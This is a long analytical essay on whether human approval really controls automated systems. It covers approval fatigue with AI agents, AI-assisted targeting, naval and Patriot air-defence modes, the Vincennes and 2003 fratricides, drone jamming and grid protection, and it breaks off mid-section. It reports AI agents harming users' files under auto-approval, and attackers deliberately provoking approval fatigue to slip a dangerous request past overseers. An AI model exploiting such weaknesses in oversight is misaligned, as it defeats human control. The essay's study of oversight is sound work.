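People who had to approve every action still allowed two in five of those they should have stopped. They spent about 142 seconds on the whole day, or roughly 8 seconds per action. Some of the mistaken approvals were harmless, such as letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone did. Excluding that call, they still allowed about 32% of the actions they should have stopped.

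The people who wrote their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most of the actions they were asked about. Perhaps having written the rules made them feel protected. But this group was not recruited fully at random, and its members saw only the actions their rules sent back to them, so the 66.8% is not strictly comparable with the other figures. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so an approver's sense of control is poor evidence of actual control.

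Nothing real was at stake in Yan's experiment, but reports from actual use show similar problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that human review contributed to the trouble in 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, typically to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but did not make clear what it would do to the files. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, found that only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Most found supervision demanding even when the agent reduced their workload.

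AI companies recognise the problem of "approval fatigue", in which people get used to confirming requests and stop reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, in submissions to the US government, both described it as a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to provoke it on purpose. An intruder could do this in a control room by sending operators many harmless requests before the dangerous one.

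### How approvers lose their skill

An approver who can judge a system's actions at first may lose that ability over time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The better an automatic system works, the less practice its operators get, yet they must take over in the situations it cannot handle. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents extend this problem to checking, so that long use of a system weakens the abilities its overseers need.

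Some direct evidence comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods rather than running a controlled trial, so other changes may have contributed. But the doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months.

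Reliable machines also make people check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Halving a machine's error rate may therefore cause operators to miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

The most disputed field evidence concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of it in +972 Magazine. They said an officer often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The army reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. One source described constant pressure from superiors to supply more targets.

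The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine every target independently. Based on later reporting by the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions made in seconds were "likely incorrect". They think the results reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

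Outsiders cannot settle this without the military's records. If Abraham's sources were right, the check was almost useless, because it could not catch a man whom the system had wrongly marked as a militant. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision came earlier, when commanders set the confidence level at which a person became a target. Officers who approved individual strikes worked from the targets that this threshold produced.

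On 28 February 2026, in the opening strikes of the Iran war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, which describes a preliminary military assessment, American maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school, and it had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. It is unclear whether AI contributed to the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people.

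A reviewer who checked the target against the same outdated map would have approved it. More time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to check another source, such as recent photographs.

Even members of Congress who oversee the military may not know whether a person is always involved in approving strikes. When asked, Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, replied, "I don’t have that kind of fidelity into it," according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

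On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This was probably the hearing listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, with witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere. *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (Lenta.ru, 2026), a Russian summary of the news report, gives the report's conclusion that the growing problem is whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice. The concern is reasonable, but it is a warning about what may happen, and nobody has published measurements of how long American officers spend on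 each target.

### A thousand recommendations in one shift

If software sends one reviewer 1,000 recommendations during an eight-hour shift, the reviewer has about 29 seconds for each, without breaks. If each recommendation needs five minutes, the work takes about 83 hours, and the employer would need 11 reviewers on the shift.

Real targeting has reached comparable volumes. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* reports that about 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. According to Just Security, a Pentagon official later stated under oath that American forces had used over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes.

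The pace doesn't prove that anyone rushed. Several reviewers can work at once, and staff may have prepared many targets before the war. Two people on duty around the clock could spend five minutes on each of the 2,000 targets. Spending two hours on each would take about 42 people on duty at all times, which a large military can provide.

AI targeting software may leave too few people to check its recommendations, because saving labour is one of the reasons to buy it. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, needed only 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Some of the work that disappeared was presumably searching and copying, whose loss does no harm, but some may have been checking. A military that wants to show that its approvals are real could publish the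 number of reviewers, the typical time per target and the share of recommendations they refuse.

### Officers who stopped a false alarm

People have sometimes caught a machine's error, and the best-known cases involve nuclear warnings. On 9 November 1979, after a training tape had put a simulated Soviet attack on American warning screens, officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly. The stations had detected no missiles, and within minutes the officers concluded that the alarm was false. On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines, but the missile counts made little sense, displays differed between command posts, and the sensors showed nothing. Engineers later traced the fault to a cheap computer chip.

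On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later said he had been far from certain. He reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew the system was new and had faults. Operators watching the satellite images could not see a launch, but ground radar could not yet confirm or rule out an attack. The system had probably registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

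These officers had several minutes to give their full attention to a single alarm rather than work through a queue. The Americans could consult the original sensors. Petrov had less independent information, but he understood the equipment well enough to doubt it. All of them could also wait without overriding anything, because no weapon would launch without an order. Petrov did not control any missiles, and his task was to advise his superiors.

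The alarms also looked odd enough to invite suspicion. I expect a hurried approver would fairly often catch a false alarm that reported a five-missile attack or a count that kept changing, but would hardly ever catch one wrong address in a list of a thousand.

These cases are famous because they ended well, so they are a poor guide to how often people succeed. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, describes a decision that ended badly. Radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He had several sources and full authority, but the unit had been fighting for 20 hours, and the intercepts may have led everyone to expect an enemy. Reports can agree because the people making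 them expect the same thing, as well as because they rely on the same sensor.

### Ways to make approval real

Capping the number of requests per reviewer is the most direct way to protect the time available for each one. At five minutes per request, one person can handle at most 96 in an eight-hour shift. There is little evidence that a cap improves decisions. In Yan's experiment, people who received 10 requests approved slightly more unrequested actions than people who received 18, although a session of a few minutes is probably too short to cause much fatigue. The owner must also decide whether requests above the limit should wait, which may delay an urgent one until it is too late, or go ahead without anyone's approval. Caps therefore suit planned strikes and maintenance better than defence against an incoming missile.

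**Independent sensors.** The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are good evidence for this remedy, because officers resolved them by checking sources that the fault had not affected. A bill in the US House of Representatives would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That wording could miss the problem, because the outdated map in the Minab case may well have counted as a non-AI source. The second source needs to be one that would still be right if the first were wrong. The flight-simulator experiment suggests that people also need a reason to look at the second source, so a system might require them to enter a reading from it before accepting their approval.

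A supervisor can plant false requests to see whether the approver refuses them. Airports do this with X-ray screeners by adding images of weapons to pictures of real luggage. Planting errors makes them less rare, which helps because people overlook things they rarely encounter. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching simulated baggage missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. Planted errors can also be used to measure how many errors an approver catches. An approver who catches 14 out of 20 has a detection rate of about 70%, though with so few tests the true rate could be below 50% or close to 90%.

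No study appears to have tested planted errors in weapons or power-grid approvals. The method is also dangerous, because an approver who misses a planted target could set off a real strike. The safest arrangement is to plant errors in exercises that look like ordinary work, but people may learn to recognise the exercises.

**Practice in manual work.** Airlines have the most experience with keeping up skills that automation has taken over. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. An approver could get equivalent practice by judging some cases from the original data and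 recording an answer before seeing the software's recommendation. Power grid operators can do this during a quiet shift, but a targeting team in the middle of a war would have to give up some of the speed it adopted the software to gain.

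## Air and missile defences that act faster than a person

The speed of an incoming missile and the curve of the earth determine how much time a ship's crew has to respond, whereas a targeting team can spend longer on each target if its commanders accept fewer strikes.

### How long a ship's crew has

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a ship's radar can't detect a missile skimming the sea until it comes over the horizon. The atmosphere bends the waves slightly downward, which extends the radar's reach a little beyond the visible horizon. With heights in metres and the answer in kilometres, a standard estimate of the radar horizon is:

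4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, that gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers this distance in 92 seconds. A supersonic missile at 900 metres per second takes 31 seconds. Doubling the radar's height to 40 metres extends the horizon to only about 35 km, which adds about eight seconds against the faster missile.

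Steps other than deciding take up much of this time. Suppose, using invented figures, that the crew wants to hit the missile at least 5 km away. The radar needs 5 seconds to form a reliable track, identification takes 10 seconds and the launcher needs 3 seconds. An interceptor that averages 600 metres per second takes about 8 seconds to fly 5 km.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
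| From the horizon to the ship | 92 s | 31 s |
| From the horizon to 5 km away | 75 s | 25 s |
| Tracking, identification, launch and interceptor's flight | 26 s | 26 s |
| Left for a person to decide | 49 s | −1 s |

Against the slower missile, 49 seconds is enough time for the crew to think before firing one interceptor. If the crew also wants time to see whether the first interceptor missed and to fire another, it has to launch the first one sooner, which cuts the margin to about 25 seconds. Against the faster missile, the ship is one second late even if the crew takes no time to decide. Skipping identification would recover 10 seconds, but doing so is dangerous near an airline route. An aircraft overhead can detect the missile much earlier, which gives the crew more time if the aircraft's data reach the ship.

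Ballistic missiles come from high above, so the horizon matters less, but they fly even faster. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot air defence system for over 35 years, describes these engagements as too complex and too short for a person to be in the loop.

### The modes of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Phalanx, the last-defence gun, has a range of about 1.5 km. A missile travelling at 900 metres per second crosses that distance in under two seconds, so the gun is little use against one if it has to wait for an operator's order. The crew can set it to search, track and fire by itself, or to wait for an order, which is sensible when friendly aircraft are nearby.

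The Ship Self-Defense System, which coordinates weapons on some ships, can also respond automatically in milder ways. According to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, it can jam the attacker electronically, release a decoy or launch chaff, a cloud of material that reflects radar. A crew could leave these responses automatic but require human approval for missiles, since a decoy does no harm to an airliner.

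In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff against an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode, and it locked on to the chaff and fired. The Pentagon later reported that four rounds hit the Missouri but injured nobody.

Aegis has a wider range of modes. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, who visited the Navy's Aegis training centre, describes four in his book *Army of None* (2018). In manual mode, the crew carries out each engagement. Semi-automatic mode automates parts of the process, and "Auto SM" automates nearly all of it but still waits for a person before firing. In "Auto-Special", Aegis fires at any track that fits rules the crew has entered, unless someone stops it. The crew can stop a launch without changing the rules by using a separate fire inhibit switch, which breaks the firing circuit.

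Patriot has only two modes. In semi-automatic mode the system needs an operator's approval to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator vetoes it. The operator can still use the veto when the missile is in flight. Hawley traces automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets, where mistaken identity is much more likely, so the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. But crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army became confident in it.

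### Deciding in advance

An automatic mode needs rules about what to shoot. A US Navy specification for ships' combat manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, refers to "doctrine" that crews enter by hand to adjust and select the combat system's automatic reactions. A hypothetical rule covers anything within 20 km that approaches from the north below 50 metres, flies faster than 250 metres per second and does not identify itself as friendly.

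Pre-authorisation is a person's advance approval of a class of automatic actions within set limits. An officer decides where, when and against what the weapon may fire, but does not make a separate decision to fire at each track. The officer may even be asleep when a track falls within those limits.

Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, argues in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) that the essential human decision is activating the weapon, and he considers that sufficient. His examples include CAPTOR, a 1979 American mine that sat on the deep seabed and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It did not attack surface ships, there were no civilians at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Work also notes that crews can quickly return Patriot and Aegis to human control.

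He cites the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System as evidence of restraint. This small flying weapon could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack any it found. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because the risk of hitting the wrong thing grew with the area and duration of the search.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) supports a similar view by comparing machines with subordinates. Commanders in many Western armies state their intent and the risks they will accept, then trust junior officers to choose the method. Hepworth and colleagues argue that, as machines become more capable, the human role similarly moves from control to command. The comparison has a weakness, because a lieutenant can notice that an order no longer suits the situation and ask about it, whereas a firing rule applies until someone changes it.

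The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts reach the opposite conclusion in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems. They argue that decades of automated air defence have gradually lowered the standard for what counts as control over a specific use of force. The operator has less and less to do, yet must understand a complicated machine well enough to catch its rare errors within seconds. They cite an estimate that 89 states operate air defences, so the precedent matters widely.

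Hawley reaches a similar judgement from inside the Army. American air defences have long operated under a requirement for "positive human control", but nobody has clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials consider the requirement met when there is little more than "a warm body" at the console. He adds that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

Pre-authorisation seems to count as control when the person who sets the limits can foresee what will fall inside them. CAPTOR comes close to meeting this condition, because few things on the deep seabed sound like a hostile submarine. The former Ranger officer Ramos opposes autonomous weapons in close ground combat but accepts that they may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace. Patriot's record in 2003 shows that even structured airspace can contain things that the people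 who wrote the rules did not foresee.

### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in less than two weeks, killing three aircrew. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs how it was shot down.

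The Tornado had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile heading straight for the battery. The criteria for that class were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world rather than the ones Iraq had. The crew sent an identification challenge and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

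The battery received no identification from the Tornado for two reasons. The aircraft's transponder did not answer the encrypted challenge because it had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the pilots no warning. The battery also could not use the simpler unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft carried, because nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

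A person made this decision, so the accident is not evidence that a human in the loop would have prevented it. The crew had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

According to Hawley, commanders then tried to add a check by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. The battery was in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for a ballistic missile that didn't exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it.

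The standby setting worked as an approval step, but the officer either did not know that readying the launchers would approve the shot or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crew had acted as they were trained.

In its public summary, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, identified three shortfalls:

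1. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly. Exercises had revealed this many times, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it.
2. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share a reliable common picture, so a battery could be "very much alone".
3. Patriot's operation was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust it, which suited a heavy missile attack but not this war.

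A very small error rate produces a large share of wrong shots when friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by thousands to one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that those two shootdowns made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units.

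The board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Training needed the most attention. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports from an Army briefing that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of their skills in tracking aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley found that earlier tests had revealed Patriot's classification errors, but that operators' training never covered them. The Army's own board called the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

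Requiring a person's approval can also make a defence too slow. After the second shootdown, the Air Force let Patriot units fire only with its specific authorisation. Hawley notes that getting this often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows, so the order effectively removed Patriot from the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done. Until then, the automatic system had done its main job, since none of the nine missiles caused any damage or deaths among coalition forces.

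### USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes misread correct data and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard.

The USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, took off 27 minutes late from an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later, the ship had shot the airliner down. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used the ship's recordings to work out how this happened.

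The first error was misidentifying the plane. An operator selected the Airbus on a console that reads transponder codes, but left the console pointing at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew away. The console picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator attached it to the Airbus. Iranian F-14 fighters had used the same code, and the label "F-14" spread through the control room. One officer stood up and called out that the plane might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand in acknowledgement, but nobody changed the label.

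The second error concerned altitude. In the last minute, a crew member repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and the captain's main air defence adviser passed this on without checking his own console. The large displays the captain watched did not show altitude.

| | What the ship reported afterwards | What its computer recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude when the missiles left | 7,800 feet, falling | 12,950 feet, climbing |
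| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Transponder | Military code | Civilian code only |

The captain, William Rogers, had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and most of his attention was on the gunboats. He had considered firing at 20 nautical miles but held off, partly because the aircraft was not emitting a fighter's radar signals. The ship sent repeated radio warnings, got no answer, and fired when the aircraft was 10 miles away.

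The investigators attributed the false descent mainly to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit the evidence to it. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), by the director of the Navy's history office, gives a different explanation. The computers had first labelled the Airbus as track 4474, then changed it to 4131 and gave the old number to a US Navy jet far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The official timeline gives this some support, since it records that an operator briefly called up track 4474 about two minutes before the launch, when that track was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots.

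Stress and the reused track number may both have contributed, but they have different remedies. Stress calls for training and a calmer control room, while a reused track number is a design fault that could mislead even a rested crew.

The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had seen the aircraft climbing and correctly judged it harmless. Cox writes that the captain assumed the more advanced Vincennes had better information, and so did not pass on his assessment.

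U.S. Department of Defense investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. Work goes further and uses the case to argue for automation, because software that combined the data might have prevented the overloaded crew's error. That is a good argument for automating the display, but a weaker one for automating the decision to fire, because Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. Military aircraft can also send the civilian code, so Kahn and colleagues go beyond the official findings when they state that the computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian. An automatic rule to fire at any unresponsive aircraft approaching from that airfield would have destroyed the Airbus too.

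Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the correct altitude alone would have changed the decision, but he recommended showing on the large display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A system could also raise an alarm when someone reports a descent but the radar shows a climb, and a person would still decide whether to fire.

### When the link fails

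The crew of the Vincennes controlled its weapons from aboard the ship, so an enemy could not cut them off by interfering with a radio link. A drone's operator may be many kilometres away, supervising it over a link that an enemy can jam, intercept or take over. The link also gives an attacker a possible route to the weapon. Removing it to isolate the weapon would also end remote supervision, a conflict that doesn't arise when the crew is aboard.

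A designer has to decide beforehand what the weapon will do when the link fails:

- **Stop.** A ground robot can wait where it is, but a drone has to land or crash, and the enemy may capture it.
- **Return.** The drone survives if it can still navigate, but anyone with a strong enough jammer can send it home.
- **Act alone.** The mission continues, and the jammer has removed the person from the loop.

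Forces in the war in Ukraine launch an estimated 200,000 remotely controlled drones a month, and both sides use heavy jamming. In early 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, reported that 60–80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector. Jamming was one of several causes. Drones also often lose their signal in the final seconds of flight, as they drop behind trees or buildings.

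One remedy keeps the person in control by sending video and commands through a hair-thin optical fibre that the drone trails behind it. Both armies have flown large numbers of these drones since 2024. Radio jamming does not affect the fibre, but it can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range.

The other remedy is to let the drone finish the attack. The pilot marks a target on the video, and software tracks it for the last stretch without a link to the pilot. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised hit rates from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The figures come from wartime use rather than a controlled test, but even half that gain would give an army a strong reason to adopt the technology.

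In this arrangement a person still chooses the target, but a few seconds or minutes before the strike. The longer the gap, the greater the risk that something changes, for instance that a soldier surrenders or a civilian car pulls alongside. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones it used to attack Russian bomber bases in June 2025 lost their signal and that software completed the mission along planned routes. Parked bombers on a military airfield are about the safest targets for this in land warfare. The same software would be much more likely to pick the wrong target if it were searching a town for vehicles.

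Work acknowledges that a data link would have let an operator supervise the cancelled search weapon, but would also have added cost and new vulnerabilities. Jamming therefore pushes armies towards pre-authorisation even where a person would have time to decide.

### Two automated defences facing each other

An automated defence may face an opponent that also has automatic rules. For example, two warships from rival states might be a few dozen kilometres apart in a crisis when one ship's system mistakes a patrol aircraft for an attacker and shoots it down. If the other ship's rules treat a missile launch at that distance as an attack, it would fire at the first ship, whose own rules would then permit it to fire back.

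Speed matters here because each automatic shot can provoke another from the other side. If the chance of that is 90%, the first shot starts a chain that averages 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10 shots. At 10 seconds each, they take 100 seconds, about half the time Rogers had on the Vincennes. If the chance is 50%, the average chain is only two shots.

A defence that shoots only at incoming missiles adds little to this chain, because destroying a missile in flight kills nobody on the other side. The danger comes from rules that also allow it to fire at crewed aircraft, ships or launchers, and from confusing these with missiles.

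No publicly known battle has started this way, so the evidence is indirect. In a wargame that Yuna Wong and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. This single game shows that such escalation can happen among experts in an exercise, but not how likely it is at sea.

States may also send uncrewed ships nearer to an opponent because they expect less outrage if one is lost, according to an essay published by CIMSEC, a forum on maritime security. The opponent may see the approach as preparation for an attack. The essay adds that a vessel nobody can recall would suit a state that wants to dare its rival to fire first, whereas remote control would leave it room to back down. Some governments may therefore see the lack of a way to stop a vessel as an advantage. War on the Rocks argues that between nuclear powers,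 the risk of an accidental war outweighs any bargaining benefit from such threats.

Financial markets provide the best-known model for a pause. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down steeply within minutes. Computers at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in one important contract for five seconds, after which prices steadied and then recovered. A similar rule for weapons might let a system fire a set number of shots, or operate for a set number of minutes, before a person must reauthorise it.

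The comparison fails because an exchange can stop every trader at once, but no authority can stop both ships. If only one ship pauses, the other can keep firing unopposed, and a limit on the number of shots gives an attacker a reason to send one more missile than the limit. Limits on what a system may fire at are easier to accept. A crew can restrict automatic fire to objects that fly like missiles and require approval for everything else, which does little to weaken the defence against attacks that leave no time to decide. However, the Tornado shows that "fly like missiles" needs to be defined with great care.

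In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed that rival states agree on rules for the conduct of autonomous vehicles. Their model was the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules for how the two navies' ships and aircraft should behave near each other. They also suggested marking autonomous vehicles and keeping them out of certain areas. Other states could observe whether a drone ship keeps its distance, but not which mode a ship's missile system is in, so a promise never to use the automatic mode would be very hard to verify.

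## Automatic protection and cyber defence in power, water and industry

A utility has about a tenth of a second to cut off a short circuit on a major power line, whereas a ship's crew may have a minute to respond to a missile. Utilities have therefore left that job to automatic equipment for about a century, and hardly anyone objects. Similar equipment disconnects customers when a grid runs short of power, and shuts down nuclear reactors. Automated cyber defence is much newer and must rely on weaker evidence.

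### A relay clears a short circuit

Suppose lightning strikes a line at the hypothetical substation. American grids run at 60 hertz (Hz), so the current completes one cycle every 16.7 milliseconds. With typical modern equipment, the protective relay and the breaker do the following:

1. The lightning starts an arc between the wire and its tower. The current jumps to several times its normal value and the voltage drops.
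2. The relay divides the voltage by the current. The result, called impedance, is smaller the closer the fault is. This takes about one cycle.
3. If the impedance is below a set value, the relay sends a current to the breaker's trip coil.
4. The breaker's contacts separate, and the arc between them dies when the alternating current next passes through zero. This takes about two more cycles.
5. The line is dead about 50 milliseconds after the strike. Many lines then reconnect automatically within half a second, because most faults are temporary.

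A person waiting for a light needs about 250 milliseconds to press a button after it comes on, five times as long as the relay and breaker take together.

Engineers usually give such a relay three zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips without deliberate delay. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond it, and trips after a short delay. Zone 3 extends well past the end of the line and waits one or two seconds, so it acts only if the equipment closer to the fault has failed.

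### Shedding load when the frequency falls

The large generators on a grid turn in step, and their shared speed sets the frequency. When a big power station fails, the others briefly cover the shortfall with the energy of their own rotation, which slows them down. A standard estimate of how fast the frequency falls is:

frequency × missing share of power ÷ (2 × H)

Here H is the number of seconds for which the rotating machines could supply the whole grid from their rotation alone. If a 50 Hz grid with an H of 4 seconds loses a tenth of its power, the frequency falls by 50 × 0.1 ÷ 8, or about 0.6 Hz per second. It reaches 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds unless something responds. If it falls much further, power stations disconnect to protect themselves, and the shortfall grows.

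Automatic load shedding stops a fall in grid frequency by cutting off some of the demand. Relays measure the frequency and open breakers in stages. In Spain, the first stages, at 49.5 and 49.3 Hz, disconnect pumps that store energy by moving water uphill, according to *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), a report by the Spanish grid operator, REE. At 49 Hz the relays start disconnecting customers. Engineers choose those customers in advance because nobody could decide which towns to disconnect in a second and a half.

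Britain's scheme operated in August 2019, when the loss of several generators cut off over a million customers for nearly an hour, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), while everyone else kept their supply. But dozens of trains around London also shut down automatically because of the low frequency. Many could not restart until a technician reached them, so passengers were stuck long after the grid had recovered.

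### Shutting down a reactor

A nuclear reactor's automatic shutdown, or trip, uses the same control rods and breakers as the manual switch. In a common design, four separate sets of sensors measure quantities such as neutron levels, coolant pressure and coolant flow. If any two of the four sets show that a quantity has crossed its limit, the breakers open and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds. One broken sensor therefore cannot cause a shutdown or prevent one.

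British and German designers follow a rule of thumb that a nuclear plant should get through roughly the first 30 minutes of an accident without any action by its operators. This gives the operators time to work out what has happened before they have to act.

The trip stops the chain reaction, but the fuel still produces heat, at first about 6 or 7% of full power. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat at full power still produces around 200 MW just after the trip, and this falls slowly over days. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors tripped as designed when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

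### Why engineers trust these systems

| System | What it measures | Fixed rule | State it brings about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Voltage and current on a line | Trip if the impedance is too low | The line is dead |
| Load shedding | Grid frequency | Disconnect chosen customers at each threshold | Demand matches supply again |
| Reactor trip | Neutrons, pressure, flow and others | Drop the rods if two of four sets of sensors agree | The chain reaction has stopped |

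Each system does one job. Its rule is short enough for an engineer to test by feeding in false readings and checking the response, and a crew can repeat the test every year. The system also measures something very close to the danger itself, such as the huge current that melts a wire, whatever caused that current. Its designers know beforehand which state is safe.

In all three cases, people decided in advance what the equipment may do, which is pre-authorisation, like the firing rules on a warship. Pre-authorisation is easier to justify here because few harmless events look like a short circuit, and a mistaken trip usually kills nobody. But the logic stays fixed only while nobody can reprogram it. Many relays and safety controllers are now small computers, which is how the Triton malware could attack a safety controller.

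The last column of the table does not show a more ordinary weakness. Disconnecting a line makes that line safe, but whether it is safe for the grid depends on how much power every other line is carrying at that moment, which the relay has no information about.

### Ohio, 2003

On 14 August 2003, this weakness helped to black out much of the northeastern United States and Ontario. Trees had already knocked out three major lines in northern Ohio, and their power had shifted to the remaining lines. At 16:05:57, a zone 3 relay disconnected another major line, Sammis-Star, although the line had no short circuit.

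Some invented round numbers show how that can happen. Suppose zone 3 trips below 100 ohms.

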